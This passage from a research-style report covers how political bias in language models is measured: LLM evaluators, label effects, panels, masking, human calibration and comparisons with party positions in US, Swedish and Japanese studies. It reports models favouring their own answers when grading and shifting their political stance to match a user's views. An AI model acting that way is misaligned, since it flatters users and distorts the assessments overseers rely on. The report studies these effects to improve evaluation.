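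The researchers then accounted for each evaluator's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. They also excluded two evaluators that gave almost everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, which is practically zero. The task involved no writing, however, so the evaluators had no style to recognise.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that evaluators can favour their own answers even when given detailed criteria, and that the effect was stronger for answers they identified as their own, especially on programming tasks. An evaluator may also favour other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference separately by never letting an evaluator score its own answers.

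A model that recognizes its own political texts does not necessarily rate them more favorably. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024), each model rated the bias it saw across all the models' news articles as stronger in its own. For example, a model that generally found a left-wing slant rated its own articles as further left.

### Labels that change the grade

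An evaluator's judgment may also depend on information or assumptions about the author. The simplest test is to change only the name attached to the text.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models, all now outdated, judged whether each statement was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. They judged each statement without a party name and with each of four party names, for example "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The table shows how many percentage points three of the names added to or subtracted from the probability of each judgement.

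| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right ÖVP had a smaller negative effect, which was not significant in every version of the analysis.

Ten human coders had judged the same statements in an earlier experiment. They reacted to the names of the Greens and the FPÖ but not to those of the two centrist parties. The models reacted more strongly than the coders. In an analysis using the human study's method, naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive judgement by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 for the coders. The 45.6-point effect is much larger than the 13.9 points in the table because this analysis also accounts for differences between the statements.

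A party's name can be a sensible clue to what a vague statement means, as with a parliamentary motion, so these shifts are not necessarily mistakes. But in a test of political bias, the evaluator should grade only the text. If it interprets a vague sentence as hostile because the sentence is attributed to the FPÖ, it will find a slant that isn't in the wording.

#### Who is supposed to have written it

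Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested labels on a much larger scale. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once without a source and nine times with an invented or real source, such as "a person from France" or another language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

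Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and evaluator. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most strongly in China's own DeepSeek Reasoner, where it fell by 6.2 percentage points. The effect was much larger on international politics:

| Evaluator | Change in agreement on international politics |
|---|---|
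| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

There was no visible effect on environmental topics. The models' explanations suggest that ratings fell elsewhere when a statement didn't match the views expected of someone of the author's nationality. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, because a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to an American.

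The models apparently switched from judging the statement to judging whether it suited the author. Germani and Spitale argue that this is a shortcut rather than hostility towards Chinese people, and these examples fit that explanation well. The ratings measure agreement rather than political slant, so the effect on a bias score could be larger or smaller. In *Poli-Bias*, for example, hiding the names of the countries in conflict changed the evaluators' scores only slightly.

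#### "Your own" and "another model's"

Labels can also create self-preference where none existed. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairs of selections that an evaluator had rated about equally. They labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as that of "another language model".

| Real source | Labelled as own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
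| Own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by more than 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the real source made almost no difference. In Germani and Spitale's study, however, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told that they had written the statements themselves. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the task or the model. Evaluators don't need to know which model wrote a political answer, so researchers can easily leave this information out.

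### Political preference or misread rubric

A low score for a right-wing essay may mean that the evaluator prefers left-wing arguments, or that it has misunderstood what to look for. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, studied both possibilities with seven small open models. Each model wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics, then chose the one it preferred without being told where the articles came from. All seven chose the Democratic version more often, from 52% for Cohere's Command R to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

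This looks like a political preference, but the models may have written better Democratic articles. Having them choose between articles of similar quality by human journalists would separate the two explanations.

The researchers also had the models write socialist, capitalist and neutral articles about economic news. When asked to identify the neutral one, the models were right 68% to 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When asked which article they preferred, they chose the neutral one 27% to 40% of the time, so they had no strong preference for neutrality. An evaluator may therefore give quite different verdicts depending on whether it is asked which text is more neutral or which is better. Under Anthropic's rubric, the evaluator judges persuasiveness, which leaves more room for preference than judging refusals.

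Swapping the sides would show which problem an evaluator has. Researchers could take 100 pairs of equally good essays and add heavy caveats to the right-wing essay in each, then do the same with the left-wing essays instead. These are possible results for three evaluators:

| Evaluator | Passes pairs with a weakened right-wing essay | Passes pairs with a weakened left-wing essay |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 5 |
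| Misreads the rubric | 80 | 80 |
| Prefers the left | 80 | 5 |

An evaluator with no political preference can still hide one in the tested model if it misreads the rubric. Suppose a model weakens the right-wing essay in 20 of 100 pairs and the left-wing essay in 4. An evaluator that misses three quarters of both kinds will report 5 and 1, shrinking the difference from 16 pairs to 4. GPT-5.4 mini's leniency in *Clash of Languages* probably had a similar effect, because most of the pairs it passed but Gemini failed favoured the same side.

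### A neutral point without an evaluator

*Clash of Languages* also includes a measure of slant that needs neither an evaluator nor a rubric. For each topic and language, a model writes ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten that are supposed to be neutral. The method then works as follows:

1. Another program, an embedding model, turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
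2. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell the texts for the position from those against it.
3. The classifier estimates the probability p that each neutral text belongs with the texts for the position. The text's score is 2p − 1, so it runs from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

If p is 0.6, for example, the text scores +0.2. The researchers repeated this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them to get the model's neutral point for that topic and language.

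The measure is noisy for single texts. Its correlation with human ratings was between 0.31 and 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. Topic averages matched the human ratings better, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the model did. But 88% of the total variation was between texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently.

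The results also fit Gemini's grades to some extent. Models whose neutral point varied more between languages tended to be graded as less even-handed (a correlation of −0.65). With only 11 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.90 to −0.08.

Each model's own texts define the two ends of its scale, so the neutral point midway between them can be off-centre for the same reason as with the unequal anchors of Phan and colleagues. It is therefore more useful for comparing one model's texts across languages than for judging whether any of them is politically neutral.

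## How evaluators are checked and corrected

Most methods for dealing with an evaluator's errors remove only one part of the error: the offset, the pairing error or the noise. Others remove none of it and only show that a result depends on the evaluator.

### Panels of evaluators

The simplest remedy is to have several evaluators grade the same answers and average their scores. A perfectly balanced answer has a true score of 0 on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right).

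| Errors | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual offsets only | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus a shared offset of −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Averaging cancels the evaluators' individual offsets but not the one they share. The evaluators differ from each other by the same amount in both rows, so high agreement between them doesn't prove that they are accurate.

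Adding more evaluators doesn't solve this problem. If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of r, the average of n evaluators has an error variance of:

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If one evaluator's typical error is 0.4 points (σ = 0.4) and the correlation between evaluators' errors is 0.5 (r = 0.5), averaging three evaluators reduces the typical error to 0.33 points, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it only to 0.28. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably correlated to some degree.

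*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared two evaluators' scores with those Timoneda assigned by hand to 145 answers about abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). On average, GPT-5.5 scored the answers 0.68 points lower than Timoneda did, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them 0.40 points lower. Averaging the two evaluators' scores left a gap of 0.54 points, so using Claude alone would have been better. The rubric may explain the gap, since it put "legal with limits" lower on the scale than Timoneda did. None of the answers argued for restricting abortion, so the comparison covers only half of the scale.

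In *Poli-Bias*, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores about 0.3 points lower than those of two human annotators on a scale from 0 to 3, while GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave scores about 0.55 points higher. The average of the two models would have been only about 0.1 points above the annotators' scores.

Panels can also vote on yes-or-no verdicts. If three evaluators each wrongly call 10% of balanced answers biased, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of those answers. If all three misjudge the same answers, the majority's error rate stays at 10%.

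Using a panel of evaluators reduces the effect of self-preference but does not remove it. If one of three evaluators rates its own answers 0.6 points too favourably, the average is still 0.2 points too favourable. This could affect the results of *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, in which two of the three evaluators were also among the 13 tested models. Leaving out each model's grades of its own answers would remove this error, but then the same panel would not grade every model.

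### Differences from a baseline

The same study, published in August 2026, relied on differences between scores to measure political sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its politics to the user. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy questions and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. They asked each model for an opinion on a news item, first without any information about the user. They then added a description of the user's political type, an opinion from the user, or both. The evaluators scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers subtracted the baseline:

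shift = score with user information − score without it

As in the Princeton audit, this removes any error that shifts all of an evaluator's scores by the same amount. The evaluators also never saw the information about the user, so it could not influence them directly.

Subtraction does not correct a distorted scale. Suppose an evaluator records shifts to the left in full but only half of each shift to the right. A model that moves 4 points towards every user would get −4 with left-wing users and +2 with right-wing users, and wrongly appear to accommodate the left more. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of asymmetry.

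The evaluators also agreed much less on shifts than on the baseline:

| What the evaluators measured | Rank correlation between pairs of evaluators |
|---|---|
| Baseline lean | 0.91 or higher |
| Shift when the model knew the user's political type | 0.62 or higher |
| Shift when it knew the user's type and opinion | 0.38 to 0.76 |

Part of this drop is to be expected from the arithmetic. Subtraction removes what the two answers have in common, which is often what evaluators agree on most easily, but keeps the errors in both scores. If both sets of scores vary equally, have a reliability of R (the share of the variation that isn't error) and correlate at c, then:

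reliability of the difference = (R − c) / (1 − c)

If each score has a reliability of R = 0.91 and the two scores being compared have a correlation of c = 0.8, the reliability of their difference is only 0.55. High agreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence for a claim about shifts.

The largest effects are probably reliable. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved up to 9 points to the right for right-wing users and 7 to the left for left-wing ones, while the whole range for Mistral Small was 4 points. The researchers advise caution about exact sizes and rankings when the model had both kinds of information.

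The evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.626 with ratings by three volunteers from the researchers' lab, which means the scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. This check covers the answers' positions but not the shifts, and a correlation cannot show whether the evaluators' scores are consistently higher or lower than the human ratings.

### Scoring with each evaluator alone

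When a study uses two evaluators, researchers can test whether a result depends on one evaluator's quirks by checking whether it changes when they use only the other. Timoneda ran this check in a September 2026 audit of six AI systems. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user gradually revealed a randomly assigned view on a topic such as abortion or Catalan independence, asked for the system's opinion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

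GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the tested systems, graded 27,828 answers. They decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it from 0 to 10. The main analysis averages their scores and leaves out the 6.1% of answers on which they disagreed about whether or how the system took a position.

Most results held under either evaluator. On abortion, for example, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user's view, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Three results changed when Claude was the only evaluator:

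- Grok no longer showed a significant tendency to adapt its answers on gun control to the user's views on abortion.
- A very small movement by GPT-5.5 away from the user's side on gun control disappeared.
- Claude's own movement towards the user on Catalan independence was about the same size but no longer significant. It was based on only ten answers.

The result for Grok matters most, because Timoneda's introduction presents it as one of the audit's five main findings, although a footnote says that none of the three results counts as a finding. The size of an effect can also differ considerably between evaluators even when its direction and significance do not. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion moved 0.90 points for each step on a five-step scale of user views when GPT-5.5 graded them, but 0.67 when Claude did. GPT-5.5's grades made its own behaviour look worse, so self-preference does not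 explain the difference. Its grades also showed larger movements than Claude's for the other four systems that took positions on abortion, so it probably used a wider range of scores on this topic.

The two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.923 across all topics but only 0.400 on gun control, so the overall figure is a poor guide to their agreement on that topic. Gun control accounted for 507 of the 806 answers on which they differed by at least 3 points.

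Some errors affected both evaluators. When users pressed for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied only "Yes". The evaluators received the answer without the question, and in many cases one scored it 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 was the strongest condemnation. This made Grok and Gemma appear to condemn Nazism less strongly when pressed. Timoneda corrected 75 of Grok's scores and 99 of Gemma's, and the effect disappeared. Averaging the two scores or using only one would not have fixed this, because both were far too low, so someone had to read the answers.

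### Hiding names and using another model family

Withholding information can also improve an evaluation. *Poli-Bias*, from August 2026, has the most thorough test of hiding names, though it is about countries rather than parties. Seven models analysed fictional violations of international law. Each scenario had two versions with the countries' roles swapped, such as Russia attacking Ukraine and Ukraine attacking Russia. The evaluators scored, from 0 to 15, how unequally a model treated the two countries.

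For 1,050 pairs of answers, the researchers replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y". When they replaced only the names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in almost half of the real conflicts. After they also removed capitals, leaders and typical places, it could identify both in about 10%.

Hiding the countries' identities lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points for real conflicts and by 0.05 points for fictional countries, about which the evaluator could have no prior opinion. The 0.20-point difference is due to the real countries' identities. Grading the original answers again did not change the average score, so the effect was not just noise.

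However, the total score measures only how unequal the treatment was, not which country benefited. The direction of the bias changed more than the total score did. The table shows how often a country came out ahead in pairs of answers that favoured one side.

| Country | Identities visible | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
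| Israel | 78% | 50% |

The study cannot show whether the evaluator was biased towards these countries or used relevant knowledge that was missing from the masked texts. This is a good reason to report scores with and without names in tests of political lean, where direction is the main result. Masking will often work less well for parties, because a proposal such as abolishing a wealth tax suggests which side it comes from even without a name.

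The main evaluator was Claude, and the study tested no Anthropic models, so Claude could not favor its own answers or those of its model family. Its scores could still be consistently too high or too low. GLM-4.7, from another family that the study did not test, gave the models scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did for real conflicts. But it ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), and its scores supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The rankings are therefore much better supported than the scores.

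#### Differences that have nothing to do with politics

Two long answers always differ somewhat, and an evaluator may count these differences as bias. To measure this effect, the researchers reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt and left the countries' roles unchanged. Pairs of answers about real conflicts still scored 2.54 on average, against 3.78 when the countries were swapped, so about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation between answers. Tests of even-handedness could use the same control by sending one side's request twice in slightly different words.

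The order of the answers also affects the grade. Claude graded every pair twice, with the answers reversed the second time, and gave the same total score in only 44% of cases. The two scores differed by 0.83 points on average. Averaging them removes any constant advantage for the answer that comes first.

Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the evaluators' scores. The researchers chose half of the pairs at random and the other half because the evaluators had disagreed about them. Across all 50 pairs, the two people agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.75) more than Claude agreed with them (0.50). On the random half, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so Claude was fairly close to human performance on typical pairs and much worse on difficult ones.

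### Human raters and perceived slant

For the largest human evaluation of political slant, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). These participants, rather than language models, judged the partisan slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared the answers head-to-head without seeing the models' names.

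Both parties saw a slant towards the Democrats in nearly all the models. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives more detail:

- On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.
- Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. Republicans generally saw a stronger one.
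- OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's came second.
- Averaged over all participants, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reported that OpenAI's o3 seemed left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics. In a second round in late summer 2025, participants rated Grok the most left-leaning, according to Hall's Free Systems post *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models shown.

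The study's strongest evidence is the agreement between the parties. If people saw any text less partisan than themselves as leaning the other way, Democrats would have found many of the answers right-leaning.

Perceived slant depends on the readers as well as on the model's lean. Suppose Republicans rate a text at −1.6 and Democrats rate it at −0.6. The same text would average −1.1 in a sample with equal numbers of both and −0.9 in a sample with 70% Democrats. Readers are also unlikely to notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard of.

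Tone can also affect how slanted an answer seems. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". A model could use such words and still recommend the same party's policies every time. Human ratings are the best measure of whether Americans find an answer slanted, but comparing its content with party positions is a better way to tell which side it supports.

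Hall reports that language models' grades often differ from people's perceptions, so an evaluator cannot simply replace human raters. Hall also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models to grade political bias, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results.

#### Correcting an evaluator with a small human sample

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Researchers can instead have people rate a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the evaluator's average:

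corrected average = evaluator's average for all answers + (human average − evaluator's average for the sample)

Suppose an evaluator gives 5,000 answers an average rating of −0.9. Humans also rate 200 of these answers, and their average is −0.5, compared with the evaluator's −0.8 for the same 200. Adding this difference of 0.3 to the evaluator's overall average gives a corrected average of −0.6. If the differences between human and evaluator ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.14 points.

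This removes the offset relative to the people in the sample, and it also removes pairing errors if researchers correct for each tested model separately. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) presents a more general statistical framework for linking evaluators' ratings to human ones. It also lists common evaluator errors unrelated to politics, such as favouring longer answers and scoring too generously.

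### Texts with a known political side

A researcher who wants to correct for lean rather than perceived slant needs texts whose political position is known from another source. Speeches and press releases are good candidates, because experts have already placed the parties behind them on a left-right scale. The evaluator grades the texts without seeing the party's name. An invented example shows how to use the results:

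| Text | Known position | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by a left-wing politician | −2 | −1.5 |
| Speech by a centrist politician | 0 | −0.5 |
| Speech by a right-wing politician | +2 | +0.5 |

This evaluator has an offset of −0.5 and also squeezes the scale to half its width. The correction is:

position = 2 × (score + 0.5)

An answer that scores +0.5 therefore has a corrected position of +2. Subtracting only the offset would give +1. *PoliticsBench* could not make this full correction with its three test texts because nobody had independently established the texts' positions.

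Real evaluators may need different corrections for the two ends of the political scale, because their errors can differ between left and right. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles of known leaning, the models recognised 19.2% of the far-left articles but only 2.0% of the far-right ones, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

#### The Swiss lawmaker study

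Evaluators may also judge texts from some parties less reliably than those from others. Gudiño-Rosero's October 2026 doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, provides indirect evidence. Gudiño-Rosero used the records of 138 Swiss parliamentarians from 2003 to 2023 to build agents that represent their views. Each agent judged how well its party's press releases on recent referendum proposals matched the parliamentarian's position. A language model then judged the same press releases using the parliamentarian's speeches on those proposals instead.

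Asking a model directly for a number tends to produce scores near the middle of the scale, so the agents instead wrote a sentence about how far they agreed. A program compared the meaning of that sentence with five reference sentences, from strong disagreement (1) to strong agreement (5), and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating. If the probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 20%, the final rating is the weighted average, 3.65.

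The table shows how closely the two sets of ratings correlated.

| Party | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 0.68 |
| Greens (left) | 0.54 |
| FDP (centre-right) | 0.43 |
| Die Mitte (centre) | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 0.22 |

The match was weaker for the more conservative parties, although Die Mitte's low figure does not fit a simple left-right pattern. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservatives may hold a wider range of views, or that left-wing politicians more often say explicitly what they want done, which makes their positions easier to identify. The model's training data could be another factor. The ratings may also have varied less within some parties, which would lower the correlation even if the agents were equally accurate.

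Both sets of ratings came from language models, so the study measured consistency rather than accuracy. It also tested how well agents represent politicians, which is a different task from detecting slant. But if evaluators have the same difficulty with conservative texts, their scores for right-leaning answers will contain more noise, and correcting the average will not remove it. Calibration studies should therefore report the size of errors separately for each party.

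### What a study should report

A study that uses an evaluator should give readers enough information to judge the scores. *Poli-Bias* comes closest to this, but it has no texts with known positions. Readers should look for:

- **The grading setup.** This includes the exact version of the evaluator, the full rubric and whether the evaluator saw the question or any names.
- **Separate results for each evaluator.** These should include average scores, because a correlation cannot reveal an offset.
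- **Agreement on the right quantity.** A study of shifts should report agreement on shifts, and a study of several topics should report it for each topic.
- **Controls without political content.** Examples are rewording a request, reversing the order of two answers and grading the same answer twice.
- **Human ratings of a random sample.** The study should say who the raters were, how well they agreed with each other and how far their average was from the evaluator's.
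- **Scores for texts with a known position.** There should be several from each side, on the same topics as the tested answers.
- **Missing answers.** Refusals, unusable grades and excluded answers should be listed for each tested model, since leaving them out can change a ranking.
- **The answers and grades themselves.** With these, other researchers can repeat the grading with a newer evaluator or a different rubric.

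## Comparing free-written answers with party positions

A researcher can let a model write ordinary essays, posts and letters and still compare it with real parties. This hybrid method has three steps:

1. The tested model carries out many writing tasks on each political issue.
2. A classifier, usually another language model, labels each text as for, against or neutral on the issue.
3. The researcher averages the labels into a position on each issue and measures its distance from each party's position.

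The method lets models answer in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options, and it compares those answers with party positions. But a classifier evaluates the answers, and its mistakes can change which party a model seems closest to.

### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) took the writing tasks in *IssueBench* from real conversations between users and chatbots. They collected 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 issues. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 using 1,000 of the templates.

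Llama 3.1 70B classified the texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. The lead author labelled 900 of the texts by hand to check the model's classifications. The table combines the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side.

| Label by hand | Texts | Classifier: for | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: against | Classifier: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
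| For | 370 | 347 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 157 | 22 | 121 | 12 | 2 |
| Against | 342 | 4 | 13 | 323 | 2 |

The classifier rarely confused the two sides, but it assigned a side to 34 of the 157 neutral texts. The table cannot show whether it made more mistakes with left-wing or right-wing texts, because being "for" something is left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish issue bias, a consistent stance on one issue, from political bias, which requires a comparison with parties or ideologies. They could make that comparison for 20 issues, using answers from Democratic and Republican voters on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all for), the models were on average 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models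 were opposed (about −0.5). The website's users choose to take part, so they may not represent either party's voters well.

### The Swedish election study

The Chalmers study of the 2026 Swedish election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applies this method to party positions. Röttger co-wrote the paper, which uses 77 of the IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish. The tasks include policy briefs, speeches, press releases and social media captions.

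The researchers took 97 of their 107 issues from three Swedish voting advice applications and added ten of their own. The applications also supplied the positions of the eight parties in parliament, on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree) with no neutral option. With three versions of each issue, every model received 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts. They collected the answers between July 30 and August 12, at temperature zero. Of the 148,302 attempts, 146,350 produced text. DeepSeek accounted for 1,720 of the 1,952 blanks, nearly all of which had reached the length limit.

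Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts with the six IssueBench labels. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently, but according to the paper, this check is not complete. Röttger and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash classified their English texts even better than Llama did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model classifies Swedish texts about Swedish proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the tested models.

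To get a model's position on an issue, the researchers gave "only pro" texts 2 points, "mostly pro" 1, neutral 0, "mostly con" −1 and "only con" −2, and left out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11, 1, 25, 17 and 20 texts of these kinds, so its position is:

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The Social Democrats are at −2 on this issue, 1.54 points from the model, and the Greens are at +2, 2.46 points from it. The model's overall distance from each party is the average of these distances over the 97 issues.

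#### What the models wrote

For each model, the table shows the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of the model's texts had the same label when the prompt used the neutral version.

| Model | Mostly supportive texts | Mostly neutral texts | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
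| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, although the list includes both lower taxes and higher taxes on the rich. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites arguments in favour. In IssueBench, where the neutral versions are mostly plain noun phrases, GPT-4o mini wrote mainly critical texts on 44 of the 212 issues, though some of these were crimes or hateful ideologies.

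Two proposals about gender show the same problem. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats support. Holding both positions would be odd, so these scores look more like yes-saying than politics. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, which is more conservative than the others on both proposals, so yes-saying cannot explain the difference.

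Grok was also more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the other models) and of deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 against +0.68). When a prompt asked for a particular side, however, all six models usually complied, writing supportive texts for 83% to 93% of positive prompts and opposing texts for 97% to 99% of negative ones.

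#### Distances from the parties

| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
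| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats are the closest party to all six models, but GPT is practically as close to the Centre Party, and Grok to the Moderates. None of the differences between parties is significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so Chalmers University of Technology reported that the texts did not benefit any single party. The headline of Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, calls the chatbots Centre Party supporters, a claim that the distances don't support.

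They don't prove neutrality either, partly because the scale itself favours some parties. Every party position is 1 or 2 points from zero, so a model that writes only neutral texts has a distance of 1.45 from a party that chose the strong options on 45% of the issues, and 1.75 from one that chose them on 75%. It would seem closer to the more moderate-sounding party without having any politics. More generally, as long as the model's position on an issue isn't beyond the party's own:

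distance = average strength of the party's answers − average lean of the texts towards the party's side

The paper does not report the strength of each party's answers, but GPT's column is a rough substitute because most of GPT's texts were neutral. Compared with GPT, the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral are 0.03 to 0.11 points closer to the Left Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats, and 0.02 to 0.10 points further from the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. Grok is 0.11 points closer than GPT to the Sweden Democrats and 0.14 points further from the Left Party.

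The data therefore contain a small left-right pattern that the list of nearest parties does not show. GPT may itself lean slightly, which would shift all these comparisons. Nobody has tested whether the differences are significant. A column for an artificial writer of neutral texts would be a better baseline, and the researchers could calculate it from the party positions they already have.

### How classifier errors change the party result

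Suppose a model writes 100 texts on an issue where the Left party is at −2 and the Right party is at +2. The classifier labels every left-leaning text correctly but mislabels 10% of the right-leaning ones as neutral.

| | Left-leaning texts (−2) | Neutral texts (0) | Right-leaning texts (+2) | Position | Distance from Left | Distance from Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 37 | 23 | 40 | +0.06 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
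| Classifier's labels | 37 | 27 | 36 | −0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

Four wrong labels make the Left party the closest one. If the classifier makes the same mistake on every issue, adding more issues will not help.

The error moves the difference between the two distances by 0.16 points. In the Swedish study, the Social Democrats are at most 0.15 points closer to any model than the Moderates are. The same error would probably have a smaller effect in that study, because it changes both distances equally on issues where the two parties take the same side. Even so, a fairly small error could change which party comes first.

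A check that counts only "for" and "against" could miss this mistake. If the right-leaning side is "for" on half of the issues and "against" on the other half, the errors will split evenly between the two labels. The people who label the 540 Swedish texts should therefore report errors separately for left-leaning and right-leaning texts, as well as for each model.

### When the answer is the name of a party

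Researchers don't need a classifier to interpret a chatbot's answer when it recommends a party. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice in the last week before Japan's Lower House election of February 8, 2026. Their 36,300 synthetic voters differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a city. Most also stated a left-wing or right-wing opinion on one of 12 issues, while a control group stated none. The models searched the web and chose one of 11 parties, and a simple program extracted the party's name from the first line of each answer.

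The voter's stated opinion had by far the largest effect on which party the models recommended. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the share of recommendations for the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) by 37 to 98 percentage points over the control group, depending on the model. Supporting a change raised the share for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 50 to 68 points. Gender changed the LDP's share by at most 7 points.

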